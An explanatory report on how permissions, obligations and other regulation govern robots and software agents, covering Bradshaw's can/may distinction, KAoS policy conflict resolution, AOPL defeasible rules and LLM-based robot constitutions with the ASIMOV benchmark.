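# Prescriptive autonomy: how permissions, delegation and outside controls govern what robots and software agents may do

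## What a machine can do and what it may do

A hospital delivery robot is a motorised cabinet that carries medicines, linen and samples between departments. Its sensors and maps may be good enough for it to use the corridor outside the operating theatres, but the hospital may still forbid it to go there. The robot's autonomy depends on both its abilities and its rules, and either can change without the other. For example, the hospital could give the robot a better map and keep the ban in place.

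Prescriptive autonomy is the dimension of a machine's autonomy that covers what rules allow, forbid and require it to do. The term goes back to Jeffrey Bradshaw and his colleagues at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, who worked on mixed teams of people, robots and software agents (programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf) for uses such as space exploration and disaster response. *Dimensions of Adjustable Autonomy and Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (Bradshaw et al., 2004) distinguishes this prescriptive dimension from a descriptive one, which covers what a machine is able to do in a given situation. The distinction applies to software as well as robots. For example, a program that holds the password to a company's bank account is able to empty the account even if the company's owners have not authorised it to.

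### Two senses of one word

People use "autonomous" to describe a student who has left home and copes alone, and also a region that governs itself. Coping alone is self-sufficiency, which corresponds to the descriptive dimension, while governing oneself is self-directedness, or freedom from outside control, which corresponds to the prescriptive dimension. In *Coactive Design*, a later paper from the same circle, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues take self-directedness to mean freedom from outside constraints "whether social or environmental", which is wider than freedom from rules. On that reading, a locked door reduces a robot's self-directedness, just as a written ban does.

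Engineers have tended to work on what a machine can do before considering what it may do. In Johnson and colleagues' history of unmanned aircraft, developers first had to make the aircraft fly stably and follow waypoints. Once it did so reliably, they turned to what its operators were willing to let it do by itself. (The next problem, they think, is getting several aircraft to work as a team with the people who run them.) What a machine is permitted to do does not always match what it can do. An aircraft might fly well for years before a regulator lets it out of its operator's sight, and an owner might let a clumsy robot move freely around the house.

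A single scale from "remote-controlled" to "fully autonomous" does not separate what a machine can do from what it may do. One such scale, by the roboticist Holly Yanco, rates robots by how much human intervention they need. It counts remote control as 100 per cent intervention and tour-guide robots as fully autonomous, with no intervention. Johnson and colleagues object that people can only assign the percentages in between by feel, and that the scale assumes people step in only when the robot lacks self-sufficiency. That assumption fails if a pharmacist has to countersign every morphine delivery a robot makes, because she intervenes to follow a rule and would do so even if the robot drove perfectly.

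Bradshaw instead proposed measuring each dimension separately for a given task and situation, because a robot's autonomy depends on what it is doing, where and when. A robot that navigates an office without help might get lost in a car park, and one that is allowed to choose its own route at night might have to follow a fixed one during visiting hours.

### The sets of actions

To make the two dimensions precise, Bradshaw and colleagues treat them as overlapping sets of actions:

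- Potential actions are all the actions, across all situations, that the system's vocabulary describes. The vocabulary need not be complete; it has to hold the actions that matter for the rules.
- Possible actions are the potential actions that somebody or something could plausibly carry out in the present situation.
- Performable actions are the possible actions that this particular machine can carry out, given its skills, its knowledge and the resources it has to hand.
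- Permitted actions are those that the rules in force allow the machine.
- Obligated actions are those that the rules in force require of it.

Performable actions belong to the descriptive dimension, permitted and obligated actions to the prescriptive one. Two relations tie them together. The sign ∩ stands for whatever two sets have in common:

available = possible ∩ permitted

achievable = available ∩ performable

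An action is available if the situation offers it and the rules allow it. It is achievable if the machine can also do it. Bradshaw and colleagues add that people who write rules should oblige a machine to perform only achievable actions.

Three kinds of rule determine the permitted and obligated sets. A permission allows an action in a given context, and its opposite, a prohibition, rules the action out. Technical papers call these positive and negative authorizations. An obligation requires an action when a stated condition holds. A waiver lifts an obligation in a stated case. Its technical name, "negative obligation", is misleading because it sounds like a duty to refrain. Suppose a robot must report its position every minute, but a waiver excuses it from doing so inside the lift, where the signal is poor. The robot may still report from the lift if it can get a signal, which a prohibition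 would forbid.

### A robot with ten actions

A hypothetical hospital robot is in a situation with ten possible actions. It has wheels, a camera, a radio link to the lifts and a drawer with an electronic lock, but no arm. The hospital adapted the robot's permissions from the rule book for human porters.

| Possible action | Can the robot do it? | May the robot do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Drive along the ward corridor | yes | yes |
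| Ride the goods lift | yes | yes |
| Unlock its drawer at a nurses' station | yes | yes |
| Report its position | yes | yes |
| Enter the operating-theatre corridor | yes | no |
| Record video on a ward | yes | no |
| Leave the building by the loading ramp | yes | no |
| Pull open a hinged door | no | yes |
| Lift a box from the pharmacy counter | no | yes |
| Take medicine out of the locked cabinet | no | no |

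The robot can perform seven of the ten actions and has permission for six, which are its available actions. Four actions have a "yes" in both columns, and these are all it can achieve. It has three abilities that it may not use (the theatre corridor, the video, the ramp) and two permissions that it cannot use, because it has no arm to pull a door or lift a box. It has neither the ability nor the permission for the remaining action, which involves the medicine cabinet.

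Someone with the right authority can make an unused ability available by changing a rule, perhaps in a minute, but an unusable permission stays unusable until an engineer adds the missing ability, for example by fitting an arm. A hospital that complained that its robot "does too little" would need to know whether the robot lacked permission or ability.

The sets can also change while the robot and its rules stay the same. If the goods lift breaks down, nobody can ride it, even though the rules still permit it. The available actions then fall from six to five and the achievable ones from four to three. This is why the definition of "available" mentions the situation. A list of permissions covers what is allowed if the occasion arises, and many of the permissions may be unusable at a given time.

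The hospital might also require the robot to leave the building by the nearest exit when the fire alarm sounds. The nearest exit is the loading ramp, which the rules forbid. The robot is able to drive down the ramp, so leaving that way is possible and performable, but it is not permitted and is therefore neither available nor achievable. The obligation thus violates the condition that Bradshaw and colleagues set, and the robot will break a rule whatever it does next. The hospital could permit the ramp while the alarm sounds, which would temporarily raise the number of achievable actions from four to five. Or it could waive the duty to leave and let the robot pull over to the wall, which may be wiser if people are running down the same ramp. The formalism can be used to identify the conflict but not to choose between these repairs, because that choice depends on fires and crowds.

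An obligation can fail the same condition in a way that is harder to spot. Suppose the porters' rule book requires whoever reaches a hinged door first to hold it open for a trolley. The robot has permission to do this but is physically unable to. Comparing the rules with one another would reveal the ramp problem but not this one, because the door rule conflicts with the robot's abilities rather than with another rule. Checking whether a robot can meet its obligations therefore requires an up-to-date account of what it can do. A jammed wheel, for example, may suddenly leave it unable to meet half its duties.

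Being able to achieve four of the ten listed actions does not make the robot 40 per cent autonomous, because the proportion depends on how finely the list is divided. If "ride the goods lift" were split into three entries (call the lift, drive in, drive out), the same robot under the same rules would achieve six actions out of twelve. The sets are useful for finding mismatches between rules and abilities, and how finely the list is divided matters little for that purpose.

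### Why more is not always better

The sets define three extremes. A machine would have absolute freedom if the rules permitted every possible action and required none. It would have absolute capability if it could perform every possible action. Absolute autonomy would require both. No real machine comes near this, and the extremes are useful mainly because they separate freedom from capability, two goals that the term "full autonomy" combines.

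For the hospital robot, absolute freedom would raise the number of achievable actions from four to seven by adding driving outside the operating theatres, filming patients and rolling out into the street, none of which the hospital wants. Absolute capability under the existing permissions would raise the number from four to six, because the robot could now open doors and lift boxes, which the staff would welcome. But it would also be able to empty the medicine cabinet, and only the ban would prevent this, where previously the robot also lacked the arm to do it. A new ability can make people depend on a prohibition that was previously redundant, so a more capable machine may need more careful rules even if its duties stay the same.

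Bradshaw and colleagues argue that a machine can have too much autonomy or too little. An unsophisticated machine with unlimited freedom and too little supervision may endanger itself and others, and they compare it to a child alone in city streets at rush hour. A capable machine under too many constraints never does the work it could do. They want the freedom people grant a machine to match its ability, and since ability varies with the situation, that freedom has to vary too. This is the reason for adjustable autonomy, the practice of changing a machine's permissions and other limits while it is in use.

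Johnson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They grant that a machine with too little autonomy burdens its team, but argue that adding autonomy of either sort does not by itself make the machine a useful partner, because in joint work what one party does depends on what the other does. If a nurse needs to know where the robot is, the robot has to be able to report its position; if she is to help it past an obstacle, its navigation software has to accept her guidance. Neither ability makes the robot more independent of her, so a design team that aimed for independence might well leave both out. The argument is persuasive as a warning to designers. It is compatible with the two-way division, but adds the question of what a machine's abilities and freedoms are for.

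Cristiano Castelfranchi, a cognitive scientist at Italy's National Research Council, had drawn much the same distinction. Johnson and colleagues match his "independence" to self-sufficiency and his "autonomy of delegation" to self-directedness. In *Founding Autonomy*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004) treat autonomy as a relation. An agent is autonomous from something or someone with regard to a particular resource and goal, and otherwise it depends on them. The hospital robot depends on the lift to reach the third floor but only on its battery to cross the lobby. Autonomy of delegation concerns how much whoever assigns a task leaves open. In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, Falcone and Castelfranchi explain that an agent given every step of a task only executes it, whereas an agent told to bring about a result can choose the plan, which they call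 discretion. The match with self-directedness is close but imperfect, because discretion depends on the person who sets the task, while a robot's permissions may come from people who have never given it one, such as the hospital's fire officer.

Castelfranchi and Falcone also point out that acting within a group or an organisation limits an agent's autonomy but may increase it too, by giving the agent powers it lacked. For example, a robot that accepts a hospital's traffic rules has fewer routes to choose from, but in return it may get control of the lifts and so be able to reach more floors.

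### What counts as regulation

Things other than permissions and obligations can also keep a robot out of a corridor. In *Toward an Ontology of Regulation*, Feltovich, Bradshaw and colleagues (2007) set out to collect everything that regulates people's behaviour, with a view to teams that include machines. (An ontology, in computer science, is an organised catalogue of concepts and the relations between them.) The paper defines regulation as "any device that serves to constrain or promote behavior in some direction". The definition is broad because people in a joint activity depend on one another's actions, so they need to coordinate, and to coordinate they need some predictability. Laws, customs, promises, schedules and the placement of doors all provide some of that predictability.

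They described their method of collecting concepts as "somewhat informal". They took their first examples from Paul Wohlmuth, a philosopher of law who had described the many kinds of authority that bear on a car as it rounds a bend. They then brainstormed a list and searched dictionaries, thesauruses and synonym finders. They chose entries mainly by whether they fit the definition, which required that a thing constrain or promote behaviour. Once they had enough entries to form rough categories, they sent the list to colleagues, and friends who had heard about it phoned or wrote in with more. The 2007 version held over 220 concepts in about forty categories.

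Most of these entries, around 200, are regulatory devices. They include permissions, obligations and codified rules, as well as incentives, plans, taboos, fashion, honour codes and physical law. More than thirty other entries make up the catalogue's account of authority, covering how devices come to have force and how officials come to hold office. The paper says there are four main divisions but lists five, and its authors describe three of them (what regulation applies to, who enforces it and who interprets it) as largely undeveloped.

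They also acknowledge that nearly all their definitions come from ordinary dictionaries, and that they trust the broad categories more than the distinctions inside them. One broad contrast is between law and obligation. Law-like devices are mostly written rules backed by the power of the state or a similar authority, while obligation-like devices come with a position, as the duties of a parent or a police officer do. This use of "obligation" is looser than the one in the sets of actions, where the word means a rule that requires something when a condition holds, whatever the rule's source. The use of "waiver" also varies. The catalogue lists waivers under exceptions, among suspensions of rules in general, while a technical policy uses them only to lift obligations.

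Both papers offer concepts without testing them. Bradshaw and colleagues do not compare robots whose designers used the sets with robots whose designers did not. Feltovich and colleagues do not check whether other people would sort the same 220 concepts into roughly the same forty categories, though this would have taken little effort. The sets are easier to trust without a test, because they follow from definitions and a reader can check on paper whether an obligation is achievable. A catalogue is useful only if it leaves out little that matters and its categories reflect important differences, and readers must rely almost entirely on the compilers' judgement for both.

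If physical law is a regulatory device, then gravity regulates the hospital robot, and the line between what a machine cannot do and what it may not do begins to blur. Suppose the entrance to the linen room has a step that the robot cannot climb. In the 2004 scheme, the step removes "enter the linen room" from the performable actions and leaves the permissions unchanged. In the 2007 catalogue, the step counts as regulation, as a "no robots" sign would. Grouping them makes sense because both keep the robot out, and somebody may have left the step there for that purpose. Separating them also makes sense, because a robot with faulty software can drive past a sign but not up a step, and during a fire someone can waive the sign's ban but not the step. Anyone who uses both schemes has to keep in mind that regulation, in the wide sense, can act on a machine's possibilities and abilities as well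 as on its permissions.

### Fast and slow regulation

Devices differ in how quickly they work. Feltovich and colleagues measure this speed by how quickly people can put a device in place and give it authority, change it, and enforce it. A constitution, for example, works too slowly to help someone being held at gunpoint. They propose three types as a first attempt at ordering the catalogue by speed. Their illustrations come only from human life, so this report adds the robot examples that follow, which are not evidence for the scheme.

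Systemic schemas are the customs, traditions and deep convictions of a people. They form and change slowly, but enforcement may be immediate because bystanders feel entitled to act. People who see someone burn their nation's flag, for example, may step in without waiting for the police. One such custom that applies to robots is letting passengers out of a lift before entering. No hospital created this custom or could quickly abolish it, and people will immediately block a robot that drives in too early. The robot's designers have to build in the custom, or something that produces the same result, because the people in the lift will not change their behaviour.

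Organizational constraints and allowances are the explicit authorizations, policies, obligations and laws that some body deliberately enacts. People can usually make and amend them faster than customs, though changing a country's constitution may still take years. An official generally enforces them, and the speed of enforcement depends on how close that official is to the act. A speeding driver gets away with it unless a police officer happens to see, though Feltovich and colleagues remark that roadside cameras were already reducing this gap in enforcement. The ban on the operating-theatre corridor is an organizational constraint, which a manager can issue in the morning and withdraw in the afternoon. If the ban exists only on paper, a robot may cross the line for weeks before anyone notices, but if software checks every route before the robot moves, enforcing the same ban takes milliseconds.

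Action guides shape behaviour at the point where it happens. Some are affordances, features of the surroundings that make an action easy or hard, such as a bridge or the lack of one. They may take years to build or, like a roadblock, a few minutes, but once in place they work almost at once. A post in the middle of a doorway stops a wide delivery robot of any make, without a rule or an official. Other action guides are small, quick arrangements that people make as they go along, such as promises, appointments and gestures. A nurse who raises her palm to halt the robot creates a rule, applies it and cancels it within a few seconds. Unlike the post, the gesture works only on a machine whose sensors and software can recognise it.

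The three types cannot be ranked from slow to fast, because customs are the slowest to change but among the quickest to enforce, and a bridge takes years to build but directs traffic from its first day. Speed involves three separate questions about any device. For a robot, the question of enforcement is often the urgent one, because a machine may do damage long before a slow procedure can stop it. Feltovich and colleagues were already putting one part of this range into software. They wrote authorizations and obligations, which they call policies, in KAoS, a framework for specifying, analysing, enforcing and adapting such rules.

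## Permissions and obligations written as rules

Parents can follow a rule against vacuuming while the baby is asleep, but a robot vacuum cleaner cannot, because it has no sensor for a sleeping baby. Whoever writes the robot's rule has to choose a condition it can detect, such as the hours between one and three in the afternoon, and decide which of its actions count as vacuuming. Driving past the nursery with the brush off might count if the wheels are loud. The new rule is easier to apply than the parents' version but slightly wrong, because on some days the baby will sleep at four.

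KAoS stores rules of this kind as policies, which people can change without rewriting the machine's code. Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *KAoS Policy and Domain Services*, print one policy in full. It forbids the members of an organisation called Arabello-HQ to send unencrypted messages to outsiders, and it has five main parts:

- The subject is whoever the rule governs, here the members of Arabello-HQ.
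- The action is communicating without encryption.
- The context narrows the action down, here to messages with a destination outside Arabello-HQ.
- The type is a prohibition.
- The priority is a whole number, here 1, which helps to decide between rules that clash.

The code also records when someone last changed the policy and where the software should enforce it, in this case at the sender's end.

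KAoS combines the subject, action and context into one description of a class of actions, such as unencrypted communications by a member to a non-member. The policy then attaches a type and a priority to that class. *Policy-Based Coordination in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Bradshaw, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) explains that every condition in KAoS is a restriction on some property of the action, such as who performs it or where it is directed, so there are no separate if-then conditions. This makes policies easy to compare. To see whether two policies could ever apply to the same event, the software checks whether any action could belong to both classes.

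The basic vocabulary that Uszok and colleagues describe had 79 classes and 41 properties, and users add terms for their own applications. The classes form a hierarchy, so a ban on communicating also covers email, even if email isn't listed. An administrator can build a policy from menus in a graphical tool instead of writing the code by hand. The tool offers only the choices that fit what she has already selected.

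### Four types of rule

A hypothetical vacuum cleaner can have all four types of rule. The letter A stands for authorization and O for obligation.

| Type | Technical name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Permission (A+) | positive authorization | It may clean the living room. |
| Prohibition (A−) | negative authorization | It may not run its motor between one and three in the afternoon. |
| Obligation (O+) | positive obligation | It must send its owner a message when it finishes a room. |
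| Waiver (O−) | negative obligation | It need not send that message while the owner is at home. |

The permission does not require the machine to clean anything, so its owner could leave the living room off the day's schedule without any rule being broken. Either an event (the machine finishes a room) or a state (its battery is low) can trigger an obligation. Bradshaw and colleagues build more complicated arrangements, such as roles and rules on delegating, from these four types.

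The four types make six possible pairs, three of which clash. A machine cannot be both permitted and forbidden to do something (A+ and A−), both required to do it and excused from it (O+ and O−), or required to do what another rule forbids (O+ and A−). The hospital robot that had to leave by a forbidden ramp faced the third clash. The other pairs are compatible. For example, a machine can be forbidden to do something and also excused from doing it.

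Uszok and colleagues designed KAoS to detect the three clashing pairs, even if one rule concerns a single robot and the other a whole class of machines. But some rules conflict without forming such a pair. Suppose the vacuum cleaner must drive to its dock when the battery is low and must stand still when a toddler is near. Both rules are obligations, and they concern different actions, so a check for clashing rule types on the same action would miss the conflict. The machine will still break one of the rules the first time a toddler comes near while the battery is low. To detect this conflict, the software would also need a statement that the machine cannot drive and stand still at the same time.

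### A command to move five metres

Members of the KAoS group later wrote three rules about when a robot should acknowledge a request:

1. A robot must acknowledge a request to the person who made it when it accepts the action.
2. A robot need not acknowledge teleoperation requests, in which a person steers it directly from a distance.
3. A robot need not acknowledge queries.

The waivers are based on how people normally communicate. When a colleague is asked where she is, she answers "in the library" without first saying that she heard the question. A person who can see the robot set off doesn't need a spoken acknowledgement.

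Suppose an operator steering a robot tells it to move forward five metres, and the robot accepts. Rule 1 requires an acknowledgement for every accepted action, but Rule 2 lifts that requirement because this is a teleoperation request. Rule 3 does not apply, because the operator has not asked a question. The robot is now both required to acknowledge the command and excused from doing so, which is a clash of O+ with O−. The researchers anticipated this and gave the waivers a higher priority than the duty, so Rule 2 takes precedence and the robot moves without acknowledging the command. If the operator had sent it to fetch a wrench from the garage on its own, neither waiver would apply and it would have to acknowledge the request.

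KAoS can settle such a clash before any command arrives, when somebody saves the rules. The software sorts the policies by precedence and compares each one with those below it. Where two of them clash, it cuts the lower one back just far enough to remove the overlap, a step that Uszok and colleagues call harmonization. They treat each policy as a product of sets, with one set for the actors, one for the actions and one for each further property. Let the lower policy be A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ and the higher one B₁ × B₂ × … × Bₙ. What remains of the lower policy consists of up to n pieces, and the k-th piece is

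(A₁ ∩ B₁) × … × (Aₖ₋₁ ∩ Bₖ₋₁) × (Aₖ \ Bₖ) × Aₖ₊₁ × … × Aₙ

where the sign \ stands for whatever is in the first set and not in the second. Each piece holds the cases that escape the higher policy at the k-th property after matching it on all the earlier ones.

The acknowledgement rules need only two sets, robots and requests. The duty covers all robots and all requests, and the first waiver covers all robots and teleoperation requests. The first piece is empty because the waiver covers every robot. The second consists of all robots with every request except teleoperation. Repeating the step with the waiver for queries leaves a duty to acknowledge every request except teleoperation and queries, which no longer conflicts with any other rule. If the teleoperation waiver had covered only wheeled robots, the first piece would have kept the duty for legged robots to acknowledge every request. KAoS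 also keeps a pointer to the original policy so that it can restore the full duty if someone deletes the waivers.

If the duty had priority over the waiver instead, the software would subtract the duty from the waiver. Nothing would be left of the waiver, because the duty covers all requests, including teleoperation requests, and the robot would announce each small movement of the joystick. The order of priority matters much more for an exception than for a general rule, because a general rule that is overridden still applies to the cases outside the exception, while an overridden exception no longer applies to anything.

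If a policy's author sets no priority, KAoS may take one from the person who defined the policy or from the class of action it controls. If two policies have the same priority number, the more recently updated one takes precedence. This matches the intuition that newer instructions replace older ones, but a minor edit can change the robot's behavior by accident. If someone corrects a small mistake in the duty to acknowledge a week after writing the waivers, the duty becomes the newest rule and overrides both of them. If the policies are equal in every respect, the software may ask a person to choose, and if it cannot remove a clash, it warns the author and identifies the other policy. Uszok and colleagues planned to add other grounds for precedence, including the authority of whoever imposed each rule and whether the narrower rule should win. Favoring the narrower rule would have protected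 the waivers without any priority numbers.

Even with the right priorities, the waiver does not quite work as intended. The reason for it was that the operator can see the robot respond, but the rule applies to teleoperation whether or not the robot is visible. If the robot is behind a stack of crates, the operator cannot see it respond and gets no acknowledgement. A companion rule limits the harm by requiring the robot to report a failed action, but the robot is still silent while it is moving. Software that compares rules with one another cannot detect that "teleoperation" was used as a proxy for "visible".

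Uszok and colleagues tested the method's speed on a desktop computer of the early 2000s. Resolving a conflict took a fraction of a second, but loading each new policy into the reasoning software took about ten times as long, for reasons they did not fully understand. They call these tests limited. The tests also don't show whether administrators using the menus end up with the rules they meant to write, and mistakes there are more likely to cause trouble than slow processing.

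### Actions that no rule mentions

Suppose a software update lets the vacuum cleaner photograph each room and send the pictures to its manufacturer. The owner wrote her rules before the update, and none of them mentions photographs, so KAoS applies a default. Under default-allow, a machine may do anything that no rule forbids, so the vacuum cleaner may send the pictures. Default-deny prevents it from sending them, because a machine may then do only what some rule permits.

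Default-deny gives the better result here, but not always. The same machine might detect water spreading across the kitchen floor and be able to sound an alarm that its maker intended for low batteries. Under default-deny, it stays quiet unless a rule permits it to use the alarm for leaks. Each default treats all unforeseen actions alike, so the choice between them depends on whether wrongly permitting an action is worse than wrongly forbidding one. That depends on whether doing nothing is safe, as it usually is for a vacuum cleaner, which is merely in the way when it stops, but not for a car on a motorway, where stopping may kill someone.

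Switching the default also changes which of the other rules have any effect, even if an administrator leaves those rules as they are. Under default-deny, a prohibition matters only if it narrows a broader permission, as when the machine may clean the whole ground floor except the study. Permissions have no effect under default-allow unless they make an exception to a prohibition.

In KAoS each domain, meaning any group of people, machines or programs under common administration, has its own default. A machine can belong to several domains, and if their defaults differ, the one from the domain with the highest priority applies. For example, a hospital robot might belong both to the hospital's domain, which forbids actions by default, and to its supplier's maintenance network, which allows them by default. Whether the robot may perform an unforeseen action then depends on which domain has the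 higher priority, and whoever set the priorities may have done so for other reasons.

The software must also handle actions it can only partly describe. Suppose a member of Arabello-HQ sends an unencrypted message and the software cannot determine where it is going. Uszok and colleagues have KAoS assume that a prohibition applies when the relevant detail is missing and that a permission does not. KAoS therefore treats the message as going to an outsider and blocks it. This is cautious even in a domain that allows actions by default, but it blocks some harmless messages. They leave open whether the assumption suits every application, pending further experience.

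Either default applies to an action only if something intercepts the action and passes a description of it to the software that checks the rules. If nothing on the vacuum cleaner monitors the camera, the photographs will be sent even under default-deny.

### Exceptions inside the language

A priority number ranks a policy against all others, including unrelated ones. AOPL, the Authorization and Obligation Policy Language, lets a rule's author be more specific. Michael Gelfond and Jorge Lobo published it in 2008, and *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) describes and builds on it.

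AOPL has strict rules, which allow no exceptions, and defeasible rules, which begin with the word "normally" and do allow them. A third kind of statement, a preference, ranks one defeasible rule above another. Merhout and Inclezan illustrate the language with a self-driving car. The car is normally permitted to drive through a junction on green, is obliged to stop if pedestrians are crossing, and is not permitted to drive through a junction that has a stop sign unless its speed is zero. The first rule is defeasible and the other two are strict. A car that meets pedestrians at a green light can comply with all three by stopping, because a permission does not have to be used.

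The stop sign rule shows how exact an author has to be. It works if "drive through" counts as one step and the software checks the car's state just before that step begins. If the software applied the rule continuously, the car would lose its permission as soon as it started to roll.

In AOPL, the duty to acknowledge and its exception for teleoperation could take this form, where the sign ¬ means "not":

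d1: normally obl(acknowledge(R)) if accepted(R)

d2: normally ¬obl(acknowledge(R)) if accepted(R), teleoperation(R)

prefer(d2, d1)

The last line ranks the waiver above the duty regardless of which is newer, so correcting a mistake in d1 would not change that order. An author who noticed the problem with the crates could add a rule that normally requires an acknowledgement when the robot is out of sight, and rank it above d2. She would then have to consider exceptions to the new rule too. AOPL can also express an obligation to refrain, which is not among KAoS's four types. The position of the negation sign distinguishes "obliged not to sound the horn", written obl(¬horn), from "not obliged to sound the horn", written ¬obl(horn).

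A strict rule in AOPL has no exceptions, but a machine may still be able to break it. In Merhout and Inclezan's program, each violation adds penalty points, and the program looks for the plan with the fewest. They tested it on hospital nurse rosters with twenty policies. Leaving a shift short of staff breaks a strict rule and adds five points plus one for each missing nurse. Ignoring a nurse's preference for a particular shift or day off adds three. A roster that leaves one shift a nurse short (six points) therefore ranks above one that ignores three preferences (nine points), so several weaker rules can together outweigh a strict one. This may suit a roster, because the manager needs some schedule even in a bad month, but it would be a poor way to keep a robot out of an operating theatre. For limits that must never be broken, the program uses hard constraints, which exclude any plan that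 violates them. One of them requires at least one nurse on every shift.

The penalties also allow the program to explain its decisions. A user picks a question from a template, such as why Zelda has Saturday 3 February off. The program then adds a constraint that rules out this outcome, draws up the roster again and looks for new penalties. The new roster incurs a penalty for breaking the policy that Zelda's first day off each week should be a Saturday, so the program gives that policy as the reason. Unlike a log of blocked actions, this explanation shows the user which rule a different decision would have broken.

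The method is less convincing when many rules interact. When asked why a nurse called Howard did not have the day shift on 8 February, the program could not search all the alternatives. It stopped when five seconds had passed without finding a new schedule, and used the latest one it had found, in which a colleague, Yanni, lost her preferred shift. The explanation included Yanni's preference and a warning that other schedules might break other policies. It also included the claim that every possible schedule giving Howard that shift would violate some policy, which the program could not establish without finishing the search.

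Merhout and Inclezan showed both explanations to twelve people. Nine immediately said that each one made sense, but five wanted more information about Howard. The sample is too small for the percentages to mean much. The researchers also asked only whether the explanations were understandable, and not whether they helped anyone find a badly written rule, which would be more useful for someone in charge of a robot to know. Nobody in the study was dealing with a robot, although the researchers report that they also tried the framework on a planning problem.

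### Constitutions for robots

All the rules so far depend on somebody translating human concerns into terms the software knows. Large language models make much of that work unnecessary because they can read a rule in English. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) calls a set of such rules a robot constitution and places it at the start of the prompt, the text that a model receives with each request. The paper is about semantic safety, its term for the common-sense precautions that nobody could list in full, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove, not serving peanuts to someone with an allergy, and not pointing a knife at a person.

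Since people cannot list these dangers, the team used models to generate examples. They started with ordinary pictures of homes and offices, taken by robots or by people wearing cameras. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model that can interpret images, proposed a dangerous addition to each scene, such as a chainsaw on a table, and an image generator produced the altered picture. Gemini then generated contexts for the scene, instructions that a robot might receive in each context, and rules that would prevent harm. One rule for the chainsaw scene was never to point a running chainsaw at a living being. The contexts matter because picking up the chainsaw may be right for a demolition robot but wrong for a robot butler clearing the dining table.

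This process yields far too many narrow rules, so the researchers tried several ways to condense them into a constitution. One was to select rules at random. Another was to have a model summarise them by theme, which turned 765 rules into a constitution of 306 lines. The best results came from a method called auto-merge, which goes through the list and adds a rule only if the constitution does not already cover it and it does not conflict ethically with the rules already there.

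A model also looked for gaps in the rules, a process called auto-amending. It invented a situation in which a rule gave the wrong answer, wrote an amendment to deal with it, and repeated this until it could find no more. For example, Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, and read strictly it would prevent a robot surgeon from making the first cut. The amendment tells the robot to minimise harm instead. After about ten rounds, the rules tended to be general and wordy.

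Sermanet and colleagues built the ASIMOV benchmark to measure how well a model with a constitution judges instructions. Some of its questions come from the altered pictures, some come from injury reports by American hospitals, and others are ethical dilemmas, many of them based on science fiction. The model reads the constitution, the situation and an instruction, and decides whether the instruction violates the constitution and is therefore undesirable. The score is the percentage of cases in which this verdict matches the label people gave. In one example, a robot chef has to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Gemini found a violation, cited the rule about fire hazards and suggested turning off the stove first.

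The evaluation questions contain 2,273 instructions, and people supplied 1,140 labels. The best result with a generated constitution was 84.3 per cent agreement, higher than with no constitution or with human-written ones. Auto-amending raised agreement for one generated constitution from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent. Constitutions generated entirely from pictures also improved the answers about hospital injuries, so the models were not simply matching each rule to the kind of scene it came from. Long, detailed constitutions held up better when the researchers told the model to treat good as bad.

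These scores measure how well a model judges instructions, not how often a robot would cause harm. An agreement of 84.3 per cent means that the model and the people disagreed in roughly one case in six, but the score does not distinguish approving something dangerous from refusing something harmless. A robot that only annoyed people by refusing harmless instructions could therefore have the same score as one that approved instructions that could kill someone. The labels also reflect what people find desirable, which is broader than safety and varies from person to person.

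The results also call for caution because Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote both the rules and most of the questions. The researchers kept the evaluation questions separate from the material behind the rules, and people supplied the labels. Even so, a constitution may do well partly because the same model produced the hazards in both the rules and the test. Any hazards it tends to omit would be missing from both. The hospital reports reduce this problem because they describe real injuries, although Gemini turned them into questions. The researchers also collected a small set of everyday scenes by hand to guard against this bias. The scores are for models from early 2025, and newer models may do better.

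### Precision and coverage

KAoS would let a kitchen robot with permission to move objects put a soft toy on a hot stove unless someone had written a rule about hot surfaces. Switching to default-deny would not help, because the general permission to move objects already covers the action. A rule against placing anything on a hot stove would also exclude pans, so the rule writer would need to define a class of objects that may be heated. A robot with a constitution written in ordinary language needs only a rule against creating hazards and a model that can predict that the toy could catch fire. Such a constitution has a clear advantage for dangers like this, which are numerous and individually unlikely.

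Ordinary language loses that advantage when rules conflict. One of the constitutions that the DeepMind team produced by auto-merge requires the robot to obtain consent before any action, and also not to hesitate to activate emergency systems. Taken literally, these rules conflict if a fire breaks out while everyone is asleep, even though auto-merge is supposed to keep out conflicting rules. Raising the alarm is the sensible response, and the one most readers would want, but the text doesn't rank the two rules, so different models might resolve the conflict differently. In KAoS, the first rule would be a prohibition on acting without consent and the second an obligation to act, and the software would detect the conflict when the administrator saved them.

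The two approaches also differ in how easily people can correct them. If the hospital robot enters a forbidden corridor because of a faulty policy, an administrator can find the policy, change it and work out what else the change affects. A constitution is easier to read, but an editor who rewrites one sentence cannot calculate the effect. She has to run the model on many cases to see what changes, and good results on those cases do not guarantee a good result on the next one. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review and edit a constitution before any robot uses it. They do not recommend a single constitution for every robot, because laws and customs differ, and they offer theirs for research only.

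It would be sensible to write the few limits that must never vary as formal rules, and to have a model with a constitution judge the remaining actions. The model should be able to refuse an action that the formal rules permit, but not to allow one that they forbid, so that a mistake in its judgement can never lead the robot to open the door to the operating theatre. The robot would then refuse more often than under the formal rules or the constitution alone, including some requests that its staff would have approved.

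## Who may command a machine and change its rules

A nurse can command a hospital robot within its rules, but changing those rules takes a different power, which the manager holds. If the manager has banned the robot from the operating-theatre corridor, it will refuse when the nurse asks it to collect a sample there. Somebody or something also has to enforce the ban, such as a program that checks each route or a porter at the door. And if the sample is in the lobby where the corridor begins, somebody has to interpret the ban to decide whether it covers the lobby.

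One person may hold all these powers, as the owner of a vacuum cleaner does at home. In a hospital, several people share them, sometimes without knowing it. A programmer who turns "the theatre corridor" into coordinates on the robot's map has to decide where the corridor ends, so she interprets the ban even though nobody appointed her to do so. If she leaves the lobby out, the robot will drive through it every day.

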